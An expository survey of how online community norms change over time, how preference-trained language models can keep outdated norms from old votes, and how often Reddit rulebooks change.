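# Changing norms in online communities and AI models trained on past behaviour

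## Norms, records of behaviour and preference training

Online communities, such as discussion forums and question-and-answer sites, keep long records of what members posted and how other members responded. Developers train AI language models on these records, partly because the votes and replies show which answers people liked. But communities' norms change, and a model that learned from the older part of a record may keep producing a kind of reply that the community no longer accepts.

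Members of Server Fault, a site for system administrators on the Stack Exchange question-and-answer network, used to upvote some answers that were little more than a link to another website, and askers sometimes accepted them. By January 2016, members were debating what to do with these old answers, which at least some of them thought fell below current standards. Tolerance for such answers varies across the network, but *Why and how are some answers deleted?*, a help page for Stack Overflow's team product, now lists answers that are "barely more than a link to an external site" among those that may be removed.

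The old votes are still available as training data. *StackExchange Paired*, a public dataset of more than ten million examples, pairs answers to the same question, one rated higher than the other. Its makers converted the text to a simpler format, formed the pairs, kept at most ten per question and shuffled the result. None of these steps takes account of when anyone wrote or rated an answer. If a developer trained a model only on pairs from the early years, and link-only answers were rated higher in enough of them, the model would learn to favour a kind of answer that moderators may now delete.

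### Norms and written rules

A norm is a community's shared expectation about acceptable conduct, whether or not it is written down. A written rule is a norm that moderators have published. On Reddit, which is made up of topic communities called subreddits, paid administrators govern the whole site and volunteer moderators set each subreddit's rules. *Exit, Voice, and Institutional Change in Reddit* (2026) gives the example of a rule on r/Minecraft titled "Keep self-promotion to a minimum." Under its longer description, moderators may, at their discretion, remove posts after excessive self-promotion. The rule does not define "excessive", so moderators could become far stricter without changing its wording.

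A norm can also come well before the rule. *Towards Intersectional Moderation* (Gilbert, 2023) describes how r/AskHistorians began in 2011 under a founder who believed in hands-off moderation. Its few early members developed their own norm of long, thorough answers. As the community grew, users began to upvote Holocaust denial and other myths, and the moderators turned to strict enforcement. By February 2016 the rules banned jokes and personal anecdotes, according to an American Historical Association account of a panel with the moderators. *MoMoE* (2025), a study of AI-assisted moderation, also lists rules against comments that are only links or quotations.

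Some of a community's expectations may never be written down as rules. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, gathered 317 million judgements on 2.8 million texts from seven fields. They compared models that saw only explicit criteria, in words or in code, with models that learned from the texts directly. Explicit criteria captured at least 85% of the preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, but only 61% to 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. The researchers do not claim to have shown that the remainder is tacit knowledge, only to have ruled out several other explanations. But if part of a shared judgement can't be put into words, comparing two versions of a rule page will miss part of any change.

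What people do can differ from what they approve of. Stack Overflow has a norm against pleasantries in comments, on the grounds that they distract from sharing knowledge. For *Norm violation in online communities* (2020), researchers collected the comments from a single day and then checked how many were deleted by moderators or users over the following days. Counting only the comments as first posted would have made pleasantries look like normal behaviour, because the disapproval showed up only in the later deletions.

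Members may also enjoy what the moderators restrict. *ValueScope* (2024), a study of implicit norms on Reddit, compared three science subreddits and found the strongest preference for humorous comments in r/askscience, which is tightly moderated. Its explanation is that funny comments that also follow the rules tend to be good ones. That seems plausible, but members can mostly vote only on the jokes that moderators left up, so the votes reveal little about how members would have received the rest.

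### Acceptance signals and their gaps

An acceptance signal is behaviour that researchers take as evidence that a community accepts a post. Which signals they use depends on what a platform stores. *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (Gerard and Volkova, 2026) is a method for training models on what a community has accepted. Its acceptance signals were upvotes and the depth of comment threads on Reddit, replies and retweets on Twitter, replies and thread continuation on specialised forums, and likes and reposts on the Russian-language network VKontakte. Gerard and Volkova caution against reading any of these as endorsement or consent. The signals omit readers who never post or vote, and members who have left, perhaps because they disliked the norms that the record preserves.

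Votes are the most abundant signal, but they depend heavily on who saw each comment. Reddit places highly upvoted comments at the top of a thread and hides downvoted ones, so a low score can mean that few people read the comment. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues built from posts in 18 subreddits, partly corrects for this. Earlier comments tend to collect more votes because they have been visible for longer, so the dataset counts one comment as preferred to another only if it was posted later and still has the higher score. This does not remove the herding effect, in which a visible high score attracts further votes.

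The Stanford dataset is also filtered to exclude comments by deleted users and comments with a score below 2, so every remaining comment has been upvoted by someone. Each of the 385,000 pairs thus compares a more popular comment with a less popular one. Comments that the community flatly rejected hardly ever appear, although they show a norm most clearly.

Replies are harder to interpret than votes, since a long thread may be a long argument. An accepted answer on Stack Exchange records only the asker's verdict. Prizes and editors' picks identify a few winners but don't show whether the other entries were bad or just less good. A moderator's removal is a much clearer sign of disapproval, but a post may survive only because no moderator noticed it. Removal counts also depend on policy and tools. *Bottom-up systems at scale* (2024) found that removals of posts and comments on Reddit jumped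 in 2015 while the volume of posting hardly changed. The jump coincided with a change in moderation policy and with the arrival of AutoModerator, a program that applies moderators' rules automatically and makes each removal less work. An analyst who looked only at the removal counts might conclude that Reddit's users had become less tolerant.

The Stanford dataset also gives the time of each comment but not of each vote, because the score is a running total. Old posts can keep collecting votes after a community has turned against them. On Server Fault, a moderator, sysadmin1138 (2011), explained in *Timeline for What is our policy on "legacy" off-topic questions?* that locking a question stops further upvotes and comments, whereas closing it does not. A high score on an old post is therefore weak evidence of what members thought in the year it was posted.

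### From records to a trained model

Many methods first turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Two answers that recommend the same fix in different words would have embeddings near each other. The encoder, the program that produces the embedding, uses only the text. A fixed encoder therefore gives a link-only answer the same embedding whether it was posted in 2010 or 2026, so information about whether the community accepts the answer has to come from the votes, removals or other texts around it.

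A preference pair supplies such information directly. It consists of a prompt *x*, an answer *a* that people preferred, and another answer *a′*. To learn from pairs, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of comparisons. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, write it as

p(a ≻ a′ | x) = σ( r(x, a) − r(x, a′) )

The left side is the probability that people prefer *a* to *a′* for the prompt *x*. The function *r* gives each answer a reward, a number that stands for how much people value it. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If they are equal, it is 50%, and if the reward for *a* is higher by 1, it is about 73%.

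In the older approach, developers first train a separate model to estimate *r* and then adjust the language model to earn a high reward without straying too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It relies on a mathematical result about the language model that best meets this goal, which links the reward to the model's own probabilities:

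r(x, a) = τ log [ π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x) ] + τ log Z(x)

Here π(a|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer *a*, and π_ref(a|x) is the probability under the reference model, usually a frozen copy from before this training. The positive number τ sets how strongly the method penalises departures from the reference, and log is the natural logarithm. Z(x) is a constant that depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one answer from that of another. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the DPO loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

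L(π) = Σ −log σ( τ log [ π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x) ] − τ log [ π(a′|x) / π_ref(a′|x) ] )

The sum Σ runs over all pairs in the dataset. The expression inside σ is the margin, or how much higher the model implicitly scores the preferred answer than the other one.

For example, early voters on a question about configuring a web server might prefer a link-only answer *a* to a full explanation *a′*. Before training, the model and the reference are identical, so both ratios are 1, the margin is 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. If training then doubles the probability of the link-only answer and halves that of the explanation, the margin with τ = 0.5 is 0.5 × log 2 − 0.5 × log 0.5 = 0.693. The implied probability that people prefer the link rises to 0.667, and the loss falls to 0.405, so the model has improved as measured by the loss.

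Neither formula includes the date of a judgement. The record might hold ten judgements of these two answers, nine early ones preferring the link and one recent one preferring the explanation. The total loss is then lowest when the model puts the probability of preferring the link at 0.9, the share of judgements on that side. With five judgements each way, that probability is 0.5, even if the community firmly preferred one answer before the change and firmly preferred the other after it. Son and colleagues point out that standard methods assume fixed preferences, so they treat a real change of mind as noise in the labels and give old data as much weight as new. Their version of DPO gives older pairs less weight.

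### Language drift and norm drift

An old record can differ from the present in two ways. Let *x* now stand for the question and answer that the community judges together, and let *y* stand for the community's verdict, accept or reject. P(x), which describes how common each kind of post is, can change, and so can P(y|x), the probability of a verdict given a particular post.

Language drift is a change over time in the words and topics people use, and so in P(x). *Computational Sociolinguistics* (Nguyen, Doğruöz and colleagues, 2015), a survey of computational work on language and society, describes one way this happens. Speakers depart from the usual wording to convey something indirectly, others adopt the new usage, and it becomes conventional. Topics can also change while norms stay the same, as when members of a cooking forum start asking about air fryers but still reward careful, tested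 answers.

Norm drift is a change over time in how a community judges the same content, which makes it a change in P(y|x). The link-only answer is one example, because the community's verdict can change while the text stays the same. The "legacy" questions that sysadmin1138 discussed in 2011 are another, because they were on topic when members asked them but later became off topic.

A forum's overall removal rate can change because moderators apply different norms or because people post different things. Suppose a fifth of the posts on a forum concern diet supplements, and moderators remove 40% of those and 5% of everything else. The overall removal rate is 12%. If supplement posts grow to two fifths of the total and the moderators judge exactly as before, the rate rises to 19%. It also rises to 19% if the share of supplement posts stays the same but moderators start removing 75% of them.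 To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to compare earlier and later decisions on the same or closely matched posts.

If most of the removed posts in a training set come from one period and most of the surviving posts from another, a model can tell them apart by each period's vocabulary without learning anything about the norm. Spangher and colleagues checked whether any of their criteria had a similar fault by reflecting something outside the text, such as the time of day a post was made.

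### Stale alignment

Stale alignment occurs when a model follows norms recorded in its training data that the community no longer holds. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, part of a course on training models from human feedback, notes more generally that preferences change over time and calls this a problem for developers who collect a label once and train on it repeatedly. Gerard and Volkova recommend their method for stable communities and call for continued monitoring for drift.

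An old dataset is not enough to show that a particular model is stale. First, there must be verdicts that members gave in a known period, to establish the earlier norm. Second, a different norm must have applied later to comparable content, since otherwise the change might be language drift. Third, the model must follow the earlier norm when the two conflict. For link-only answers, the old votes and the present rule partly meet the first two requirements, although the votes are undated and a rule is not the same as members' judgement. To test the third, someone would have to present the model with new questions and both kinds of answer, and see which it favours. They would also need to compare it with a similar model trained on later pairs, because a model might favour short answers for reasons unrelated to the age of its data.

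The usual accuracy tests do not provide this evidence. The Stanford dataset's training and test sets contain different posts, but the split was random with respect to norms and had no cut-off date. SteamSHP-XL, the larger preference model from the same team, reached 72.8% accuracy on the test data. All the posts date from before 2023, so this figure measures how well the model predicts votes from that period. A community could have reversed its judgement since then without affecting the figure.

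## How a model learns from what a community has accepted

DPO requires preference pairs, and most communities have no ready-made ones. Their archives contain posts, and perhaps likes or replies, but no record of which of two answers members preferred. Paying outsiders to supply these judgements is expensive and may do harm in a support group for people with eating disorders.

One alternative is to describe the community to a general-purpose model and rely on what the model already knows. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits. The task was to tell comments in the top 5% of their subreddit by score from comments below the 70th percentile. The measure was AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen popular comment above a randomly chosen unpopular one, so guessing gives 0.5. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, reached at most 0.62, even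 when it was given a description of the subreddit and the comment above the one it was judging. Much smaller models, each trained on one subreddit's comments, averaged 0.74, and a single model trained on all 15 subreddits did nearly as well. The prompted models often rejected short, joking or profane comments that members had liked. Newer general-purpose models may be better at this task.

In *Community-Cross-Instruct*, He, Chu and colleagues (2024) had already trained a model on an archive without labels. An advanced language model turned a community's discussions into instructions with matching answers, and a second model learned from these to respond as the community would. The researchers tested this method on political and diet communities on Reddit. The second model had examples to imitate, but no pairs of a better and a worse answer. Density-guided response optimization, which Gerard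 and Volkova introduced in March 2026, builds such pairs from the archive.

### Density-guided response optimization

The method assumes that the replies a community accepts tend to resemble one another. Their embeddings should then crowd together, while those of unwelcome replies should lie in emptier areas. Gerard and Volkova use this crowding, or density, as a stand-in for preference. Suppose a developer wants a model to answer questions as the members of a baking forum would, and the next question is why a loaf has not risen. The method works as follows:

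1. An encoder turns every archived question and every accepted reply into an embedding. Gerard and Volkova used an off-the-shelf encoder, and two others changed the accuracy by no more than two percentage points.
2. The program finds the 150 archived questions closest to the new one and collects the accepted replies to them.
3. It scores each candidate answer by how near it lies to the collected replies.
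4. It ranks the candidates and forms a preference pair, with the higher-scoring answer marked as preferred.
5. The developer trains the language model on these pairs with ordinary DPO.

The score in the third step is a kernel density estimate:

log p(x | h, c) ∝ log [ (1/|B(h)|) Σ_{j ∈ B(h)} K_σ(x, x_j) ]

*x* is the embedding of the candidate, *h* is the question with any earlier conversation, and *c* is the community. B(h) is the set of archived questions nearest to *h*, |B(h)| is the number of questions in that set, and x_j is the embedding of an accepted reply to question *j*. The kernel K_σ measures how close two embeddings are. It is usually exp(−d²/2σ²), where *d* is the distance between them, so it equals 1 when they are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how fast it falls, and the program chooses σ from the typical distance between points. A candidate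 with many accepted replies close by gets a high average.

Each accepted reply in the neighbourhood has the same weight in this sum. Votes can affect which replies enter the pool, but a reply in the pool with 5,000 upvotes adds no more than one with five, and a reply from 2012 adds as much as one from last week.

The method picks a winner even when every candidate is bad. Gerard and Volkova give an example from an eating-disorder community discussing whether to buy the weight-loss drug semaglutide from compounding pharmacies, which mix their own medicines. One generated candidate was at least about those pharmacies, but the other, a definition of the keto diet, scored higher. Neither was near any accepted replies, so the difference in their scores was mostly noise. DPO would still treat this pair like any other.

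### Tests against Reddit votes

Gerard and Volkova tested the assumption about crowding on the Stanford dataset, where votes show which of two comments members preferred. They pooled the comments from the training portion, ignored the preference labels, and estimated density from the pool. They then checked how often the comment in the denser area was the preferred one. Their description of the experiment names five subreddits, but the results cover seven and leave out two of the five, r/legaladvice and r/explainlikeimfive.

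The table gives the share of test pairs on which each method picked the preferred comment. Guessing would score 50%. "Global density" skips the second step and compares each comment with a random sample of 1,000 from the training pool. The supervised model is SteamSHP-XL, which learned from the preference labels.

| Subreddit | Test pairs | Global density | Local density | Supervised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
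| r/askhr | 395 | 68% | 71% | 75% |
| r/askbaking | 1,544 | 53% | 60% | 65% |
| r/askculinary | 2,563 | 51% | 57% | 72% |
| r/askhistorians | 164 | 60% | 72% | 74% |
| r/changemyview | 1,836 | 57% | 61% | 68% |
| r/asksocialscience | 188 | 59% | 64% | 80% |
| r/asksciencefiction | 1,987 | 49% | 65% | 72% |

Local density was right on 57% to 72% of pairs, against 65% to 80% for the supervised model. It beat global density in every subreddit, which supports the choice to compare replies only with replies to similar questions. It trailed the supervised model by 15 percentage points in r/askculinary but only two in r/askhistorians, although with 164 test pairs the usual 95% margin of error is about seven points. Density also did better where the vote was more lopsided, with a rank correlation of 0.48 between strength of agreement and accuracy.

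The experiment shows that, among comments with some support, the more typical ones tend to score higher. Despite the method's name, the experiment does not show that density can separate what a community accepts from what it rejects, because the pool contained both the preferred and the less preferred comments, and the Stanford dataset has hardly any that members rejected outright.

Gerard and Volkova also trained a language model, Pythia-2.8B, on pairs labelled by density alone. They report that it recovered a substantial fraction of the accuracy of the same model trained on the real preferences. Repeating the density training with four other base models changed the accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points.

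### Typical habits and enforced norms

A reply can be typical for reasons unrelated to approval. Nearly all members of a forum may begin their replies with "Hi everyone" and not mind if a newcomer doesn't. A reply with the greeting still scores higher on density, because density depends only on what accepted replies look like.

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) found that language models make a similar mistake when they join a group. A newcomer model answered exam questions alongside two other models, which would share their reasoning only if the newcomer's messages followed a hidden rule. One rule was to replace "because" with the made-up word "brimble". In a further experiment, the rule was to include a certain symbol, but the established models also habitually used a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish", which they did not require from the newcomer. One newcomer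 wrote down the rule as requiring all four.

The newcomers that were best at following the real rule also copied more of the habits, even when the researchers penalised the copying. Newcomers designed to attend to the group's refusals copied somewhat less. The parallel with density is loose, because these models watched a conversation rather than comparing embeddings. Still, the result suggests that a record of refusals and removals would help a model distinguish norms from habits, and a pool of only accepted replies has no such record.

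### Eating-disorder communities and VKontakte

Gerard and Volkova then applied the method to communities that had no preference labels. They used posts from eating-disorder communities on Twitter (about 43,000), Reddit (9.2 million) and specialised forums (1.6 million), along with 8.3 million posts from VKontakte communities that document an ongoing conflict. They compared the density-trained model with three others: an ordinary instruction-tuned model, a model given examples of community posts in its prompt, and a model fine-tuned to imitate the posts.

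The judges were three commercial language models, which assessed each comparison three times for relevance and for how authentic the reply sounded. Gerard and Volkova say in one place that the judges compared a model's reply with a real member's, but in the table of results they describe a comparison of two models' replies, with the real one as a reference. To check the judges, they asked three experts per community to assess 200 examples in total. The language models' combined verdict matched the experts' majority in 78% of cases. The experts agreed with each other only moderately, with a score of 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

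The density-trained model won 72% to 81% of comparisons with the ordinary model and 60% to 66% of those with the prompted one. The comparison with the fine-tuned model is the most informative, because both models had learned from the same posts. The density-trained model won only 57.6% of those comparisons on the specialised forums, 56.9% on Twitter and 55.3% on VKontakte.

For this comparison in the Reddit eating-disorder communities, Gerard and Volkova report 58.8% in the text but 53.8% in the table. One figure may be a typing error. The table's figure has a margin of 3.1 points, so it is only just distinguishable from an even split, whereas 58.8% would be the method's best result against fine-tuning. With either figure, the density-trained model is modestly ahead in all four settings.

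### Dates in the training and test data

None of these tests shows how well the method works when norms change. The Stanford dataset's own split has no cut-off date, but researchers could use the comment times to estimate density from early comments and test the estimate on later ones. Gerard and Volkova report no split by date for the Stanford data or for their own communities.

The lack of a cut-off date matters more because of how the Stanford team collected posts. They started with the 1,000 highest-scoring posts of all time in each subreddit, then searched for 25 posts similar to each. A test question is therefore likely to have similar posts in the training pool, and some of them may be newer than the question. In real use, a model has to answer new questions using only past replies.

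The comparisons on the eating-disorder communities and VKontakte have a related weakness. The judges used a real reply from the same archive as their standard for authenticity. If the community had changed since then, a reply in the old style could still have sounded authentic to the judges.

Other studies of votes cover too short a period to settle the matter. Goyal and colleagues used comments from nine months in 2016 and 2017, a period they considered too short to split by time. *The Language of Approval* (2025), a study of what earns upvotes on Reddit, covers five months and warns that its patterns may not hold in other periods.

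Spangher and colleagues trained a model on jokes posted to r/Jokes up to 2018 and had it predict the popularity of 781 jokes from 2019 and 2020. Its AUC was 0.741, compared with 0.783 for the same kind of model trained on jokes from all years. The difference of 0.042 (interval 0.020 to 0.057) is larger than chance would easily explain.

Part of what the model had learned seems to have become outdated faster than the rest. With training data from all years, it was 0.060 ahead of a model that used only explicit criteria written in words or code. When both models were trained on data up to 2018, the lead shrank to 0.007. This comparison somewhat favours the explicit criteria, because the researchers based them on jokes from all years.

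The r/Jokes result is consistent with stale alignment but does not establish it. The early model had fewer jokes to learn from, and the researchers attribute part of the drop to this. Later jokes may also have been about new topics, which would be language drift. In other tasks, a cut-off made little difference. A model trained on BBC articles up to 2022 lost 0.007 when it predicted which articles from 2023 and 2024 would be among the most read, and a model that predicted acceptance decisions at a machine learning conference lost 0.011. Both losses were small enough to be due to chance.

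### How long an old norm could dominate

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates what could happen to density after norms change. Suppose each reply's embedding is a single number, its position on a line. A forum used to accept answers that were little more than a link, at position 0, and now accepts only full explanations, at position 2. The pool contains 80 old replies and 20 new ones.

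Let the kernel be exp(−d²/2), where *d* is the distance between two replies. Two replies in the same style then count as 1, and two in different styles count as exp(−2), or about 0.135. The densities are:

at 0: (80 × 1 + 20 × 0.135) / 100 ≈ 0.83

at 2: (80 × 0.135 + 20 × 1) / 100 ≈ 0.31

If one candidate were a link and the other an explanation, the method would mark the link as preferred. DPO would then make the model more likely to answer with links, which the forum no longer accepts, even though every recent reply in the pool is an explanation.

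If *s* is the share of new replies in the pool, the old style leads by (1 − 2s)(1 − 0.135). The lead lasts until new replies make up half of the pool. Suppose the archive covered *L* years when the norm changed, and members keep posting at a constant rate. After another *t* years the new share is t/(L + t), which reaches one half when t = L. A forum with a ten-year archive would therefore need ten more years before the new style overtook the old one in density.

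Near the halfway point, a third kind of reply can have the highest density. When the pool is evenly split, the density is 0.57 at either 0 or 2 but 0.61 at 1, where no member has ever posted. This depends on the width of the kernel, and with a much narrower one the density at 1 would be near zero. With a wide kernel, the method could favour a compromise between the two norms, even though the community never held that compromise.

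In real archives, the lag could be shorter or longer than in the simple case. If members posted three times as often after the change, the lag for the ten-year archive would be only three years and four months. Deleting old replies would also shorten it. If the new replies were more varied than the old ones, there would be fewer examples of each new style, and the old style could remain the most common even after it had become a minority.

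The lag would also vary by topic, because only the 150 nearest questions count. A question about a phone released last month probably has mostly recent neighbours, so the model could reflect the new norm almost at once. A question that people have asked every week for ten years has mostly old neighbours, so the model could be years behind on it. An average over all topics would partly hide this difference.

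Developers could use only recent replies, or give older ones less weight. The Reddit tests suggest that a busy community could discard much of its archive without losing much accuracy. In r/askhr, density came within 5% of its best accuracy with 50 training pairs, while r/askhistorians, the most demanding of the seven subreddits, needed 1,450. In a small community, however, a short window might leave too few accepted replies near each question, and the rankings would become as arbitrary as in the semaglutide example.

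Gerard and Volkova say that developers still need explicit human judgements where a community is small, polarised or rapidly evolving, or where its norms are harmful. Without governance, community consent and a way to seek redress, they would treat the method as a tool for analysis rather than one ready to deploy. They also recommend monitoring for drift. To be useful, this monitoring would have to detect a change while the new replies were still a minority, because in the simple case above the lag is over by the time the density ranking reverses.

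### Whose behaviour an archive represents

The density formula gives every accepted reply the same weight, so members who post more have more influence. *Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities* (2025), an analysis of activity across Reddit, found that 20% of the users who commented in a month wrote 84% of the comments, while about half commented only once. The average user in that 20% therefore wrote 21 times as many comments as the average user in the other 80%, and would have 21 times as much influence on the density if moderators and voters accepted everyone's comments at the same rate.

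People who only read are missing from the archive. *Disproportionate Voices* (2025), a study of news comments, cites a common rule of thumb that about 90% of users never contribute, so it treats its measures of inequality as lower bounds. Some silent readers vote, which can affect which replies enter the pool. But if readers changed their minds about a norm without posting or voting, the change would not appear in the archive.

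When members leave a community, their old replies may remain in the archive, but the archive has no record of what they think now. Someone who wrote 500 accepted replies and left in 2014 still adds 500 examples to the pool, and nothing in the pool shows why they left.

Data cleaning also changes which comments a model learns from. The Stanford dataset leaves out deleted users as well as moderators, who do much to define a subreddit's norms. Goyal and colleagues excluded comments that had been deleted or removed, and comments by deleted or banned authors. This is sensible, but it discards some of the clearest evidence of what a community would not accept. The Stanford team cautions that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and mostly from developed, Western, English-speaking countries.

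Even among active members, votes partly reflect who happened to be online. Spangher and colleagues tested this on r/WritingPrompts, a subreddit where members write short stories in response to prompts. Timing details, such as when a story appeared and its place in the posting order, predicted upvotes with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.79 for their full model, which used the story's text. A developer who trained a model on upvoted stories as a record of members' taste would also be training it on the effects of timing.

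Gerard and Volkova warn that a group could deliberately distort the learned preferences through coordinated engagement or vote manipulation. Using local neighbourhoods may make this easier on a single topic. In the symmetric example above, with one accepted reply to each of the 150 nearest questions, 76 planted replies would be enough to reverse the ranking, however large the rest of the archive was. A developer looking only at the embeddings could not tell such a campaign from a sincere change of norms.

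## How often written community rules change

A model trained on a community's archive goes out of date faster the more often the community's norms change. Changes to written rules are the easiest of these changes to put a date on. The Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of saved web pages, holds dated copies of many subreddits' front pages, where moderators usually display their rules. Researchers can compare one copy with the next.

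Van Koevering, Liu and Kleinberg (2026), in *The Bureaucratization of the Internet*, collected 10,183 saved rule pages from 2,281 subreddits, dated from January 2011 to July 2023. They split the text into individual rules and used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to sort these into 12 categories. Some categories cover what people may post, including rules on off-topic posts and advertising. The enforcement category covers statements about how moderators apply the other rules, for example that bans are at their discretion.

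To compare the categories, the researchers defined a measure of volatility:

V_k = Σ |c(s,t,k) − c(s,t−1,k)| / Σ c(s,t,k)

Here c(s,t,k) is the number of rules in category *k* that subreddit *s* had in month *t*, and both sums run over all subreddits and all months with a saved page. The top of the fraction adds up the changes in the number of rules. The bottom, which the researchers call exposure, adds up the rules themselves, counting each rule once for every month it appears. Suppose a subreddit had one harassment rule in January and February, two in March and April, and none in May. The changes after January add up to three and the exposure is six, so the volatility is 0.5.

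The table gives the results for six of the 12 categories.

| Category | Changes | Exposure | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | 2,710 | 2,499 | 1.084 |
| Political arguments | 721 | 824 | 0.875 |
| Hate speech | 1,237 | 1,508 | 0.820 |
| Formatting and tags | 4,596 | 6,175 | 0.744 |
| Harassment and civility | 5,093 | 7,243 | 0.703 |
| Off-topic and low-effort posts | 9,361 | 13,394 | 0.699 |

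Rules against off-topic posts were the most common and the least volatile, while enforcement rules were the most volatile. Van Koevering and colleagues conclude that communities struggle more with how to enforce rules than with what to regulate.

### Why volatility is not a monthly rate

The formula is written in months, but the archive has only about 4.5 saved pages per subreddit, spread unevenly over up to twelve and a half years. Many of the comparisons must therefore span much more than a month, so a volatility of 0.699 does not mean that 70% of off-topic rules changed every month. The archive also has no trace of any rule that moderators added and dropped between two saved pages.

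The figures are easier to interpret as a rough measure of how many saved pages a rule lasts. A rule that moderators add once and later remove contributes two changes. If it appears on *n* saved pages, it contributes *n* to the exposure, so its volatility is 2/*n*. On this simplified account, an enforcement rule lasts for about 1.8 saved pages and an off-topic rule for about 2.9. The equivalent calendar time depends on the gaps between saved pages.

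More frequent snapshots give a better idea of how often rules really change. In *Shaping Online Dialogue*, Fang, Yang and Zhu (2023) used 347,254 saved pages from 967 of Reddit's 2,000 most popular subreddits, covering the 17 months from April 1, 2018 to August 31, 2019. The median subreddit had 59 pages, or between three and four a month. Of the 967 subreddits, 487 changed the number of rules in at least one of three broad categories. They made 948 changes in all, or about seven a year for every ten subreddits studied.

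Multiplying the number of changes by their average size gives about 2,160 rules added or removed. In a sample of 100 popular subreddits, Fang and colleagues found an average of eight rules each. If that was also typical of the 967, moderators added or removed fewer than two rules a month for every hundred in place. This is about a fortieth of the lowest volatility in the table. Fang and colleagues left out changes where the gap between saved pages was longer than 60 days, but this is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

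Even the lower rate may not be typical. Reddit redesigned its site in May 2018, a month after the period began, and many moderators revised their rules around then.

### Labelling errors

The language model's labels are another source of error. Many rules are hard to label because they do not fit neatly into one category. Van Koevering and colleagues tested the model on rules that three people had also labelled, and it agreed with the majority 67% of the time. Its Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.620, compared with an average of 0.654 between the three people, so the model was nearly as consistent with the majority as the people were with one another.

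These errors matter more for counting changes than for counting rules. Suppose moderators reword "No spam" as "No spam or self-promotion", and the model moves the rule from the spam category to advertising. The formula then counts one deletion and one addition, although the norm may be the same. Moderators could also extend a weekend ban on political posts to the whole week without affecting the measure, because the subreddit would still have one rule about politics.

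The contrast between enforcement and off-topic rules is also less clear than it seems. When moderators replace one off-topic rule with another, the measure shows no change because the number of rules in the category stays the same. Such cancelling is more likely in common categories, and off-topic rules are the most common. The second most volatile category, at 0.977, is miscellaneous and includes text that may not be a rule at all, so some of the volatility at the top of the ranking could come from unclear text. I expect part of the gap to remain with better labels, but its size is uncertain.

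### Large changes and heavier regulation

Moderators sometimes change much of a rulebook at once. Van Koevering and colleagues looked for such changes by comparing the rule categories on consecutive saved pages. They counted a change as large if the two pages shared at most half of their combined rules, matched by category. They found 4,717 large changes, made up of 2,691 replacements, 1,522 creations and 504 purges, in which the whole rulebook disappeared.

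These names suggest more drastic events than the method can establish. A "creation" is the first saved page on which a subreddit's rules appear. If a community wrote its rules in 2013 and the Wayback Machine first saved them in 2017, the creation is dated 2017. A "replacement" can leave every existing rule in place. A subreddit that keeps its only rule and adds two in other categories has a distance of 1 − 1/3, or 0.67, which counts as a replacement. The most common result of a replacement was one more rule than before.

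The researchers also sorted rulebooks into seven types, from minimalist ones with few rules to strict ones that nearly always regulate formatting, spam and the moderators' own powers. When subreddits switched between lighter and heavier types, 1,160 moves were towards heavier regulation and 796 (41%) towards lighter, although Van Koevering and colleagues call the overall trend irreversible. Similarly, 52% of replacements increased the number of rules, about 40% reduced it and about 8% left it the same.

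Random labelling errors are unlikely to explain the surplus of upward moves, since they should create false moves in both directions. A change in how Reddit displayed rules is a more serious concern. Early rules were often part of a free-text description in the sidebar, and Reddit later gave them a separate panel. The researchers split the text at line breaks, numbers and full stops, so one long sidebar rule could count as several. This might help explain why replacements in 2018 reduced the number of rules by an average of 1.3, when no other year with many replacements showed an average reduction. The researchers attribute the drop to moderators using the redesign to discard old rules.

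Fang and colleagues found no such reduction in the period beginning in April 2018. Moderators in their sample added about 1,570 rules and removed about 590. Both results could be correct, because the two studies used different sets of subreddits and differed in what they counted as a change. Additions also outnumbered removals in the denser archive, so the general trend towards more rules is fairly well supported.

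Newer communities also seem to start with more rules. Among subreddits whose rules the Wayback Machine first saved between 2011 and 2013, 37% to 51% each year had a minimalist rulebook, and the share was sharply lower among those first saved in later years. These dates mark the first saved page, so some communities were older than they appear.

*Studying rule trajectories in reddit communities* (Reddy, 2023) grouped subreddits by the year they were created. In every group, at least half of the first rules appeared within a year. In most groups, communities added rules less often as they aged, but changes to existing rules showed no such clear pattern. An old community that has stopped adding rules may therefore still be revising them. The first rules were most often about civility, while communities kept adding bans on particular kinds of content over time.

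### Size, shared moderators and platform interventions

To find out what predicts a new rule, Van Koevering and colleagues paired subreddits month by month and estimated the odds that one would adopt a rule, or a type of rulebook, that the other already had. Larger subreddits had higher odds for all 19 outcomes, even after the researchers accounted for links between communities. Size may not be the whole explanation, because *Rule Development in Online Communities Amidst Growth and Generative AI*, an analysis of more than 5,000 subreddits over one year, links rule changes more closely to how fast a community is growing than to its size.

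Moderators also seem to carry some rules from one community to another. If two subreddits shared a moderator, the odds of adopting an off-topic rule were more than twice as high, but the odds were less than half as high for harassment rules and about a third as high for advertising rules. The researchers suggest that moderators can reuse a simple off-topic rule but have to adapt the others to each community. Subreddits with similar topics also tended to adopt some of the same rules, but subreddits that shared many users did not.

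The same model included periods that began with site-wide changes to Reddit. After the redesign in May 2018, the odds of adopting a rule were about ten times as high for rules about voting or reporting and about eight times as high for rules about politics, although the politics estimate rests on only 114 adoptions across the whole study. In June 2020, Reddit introduced a new policy against hate speech and banned r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump. Subreddits then became more likely to adopt rulebooks based on basic civility, but the odds of copying a specific rule fell by about 73% for rules on hate speech and about 65% for rules on harassment.

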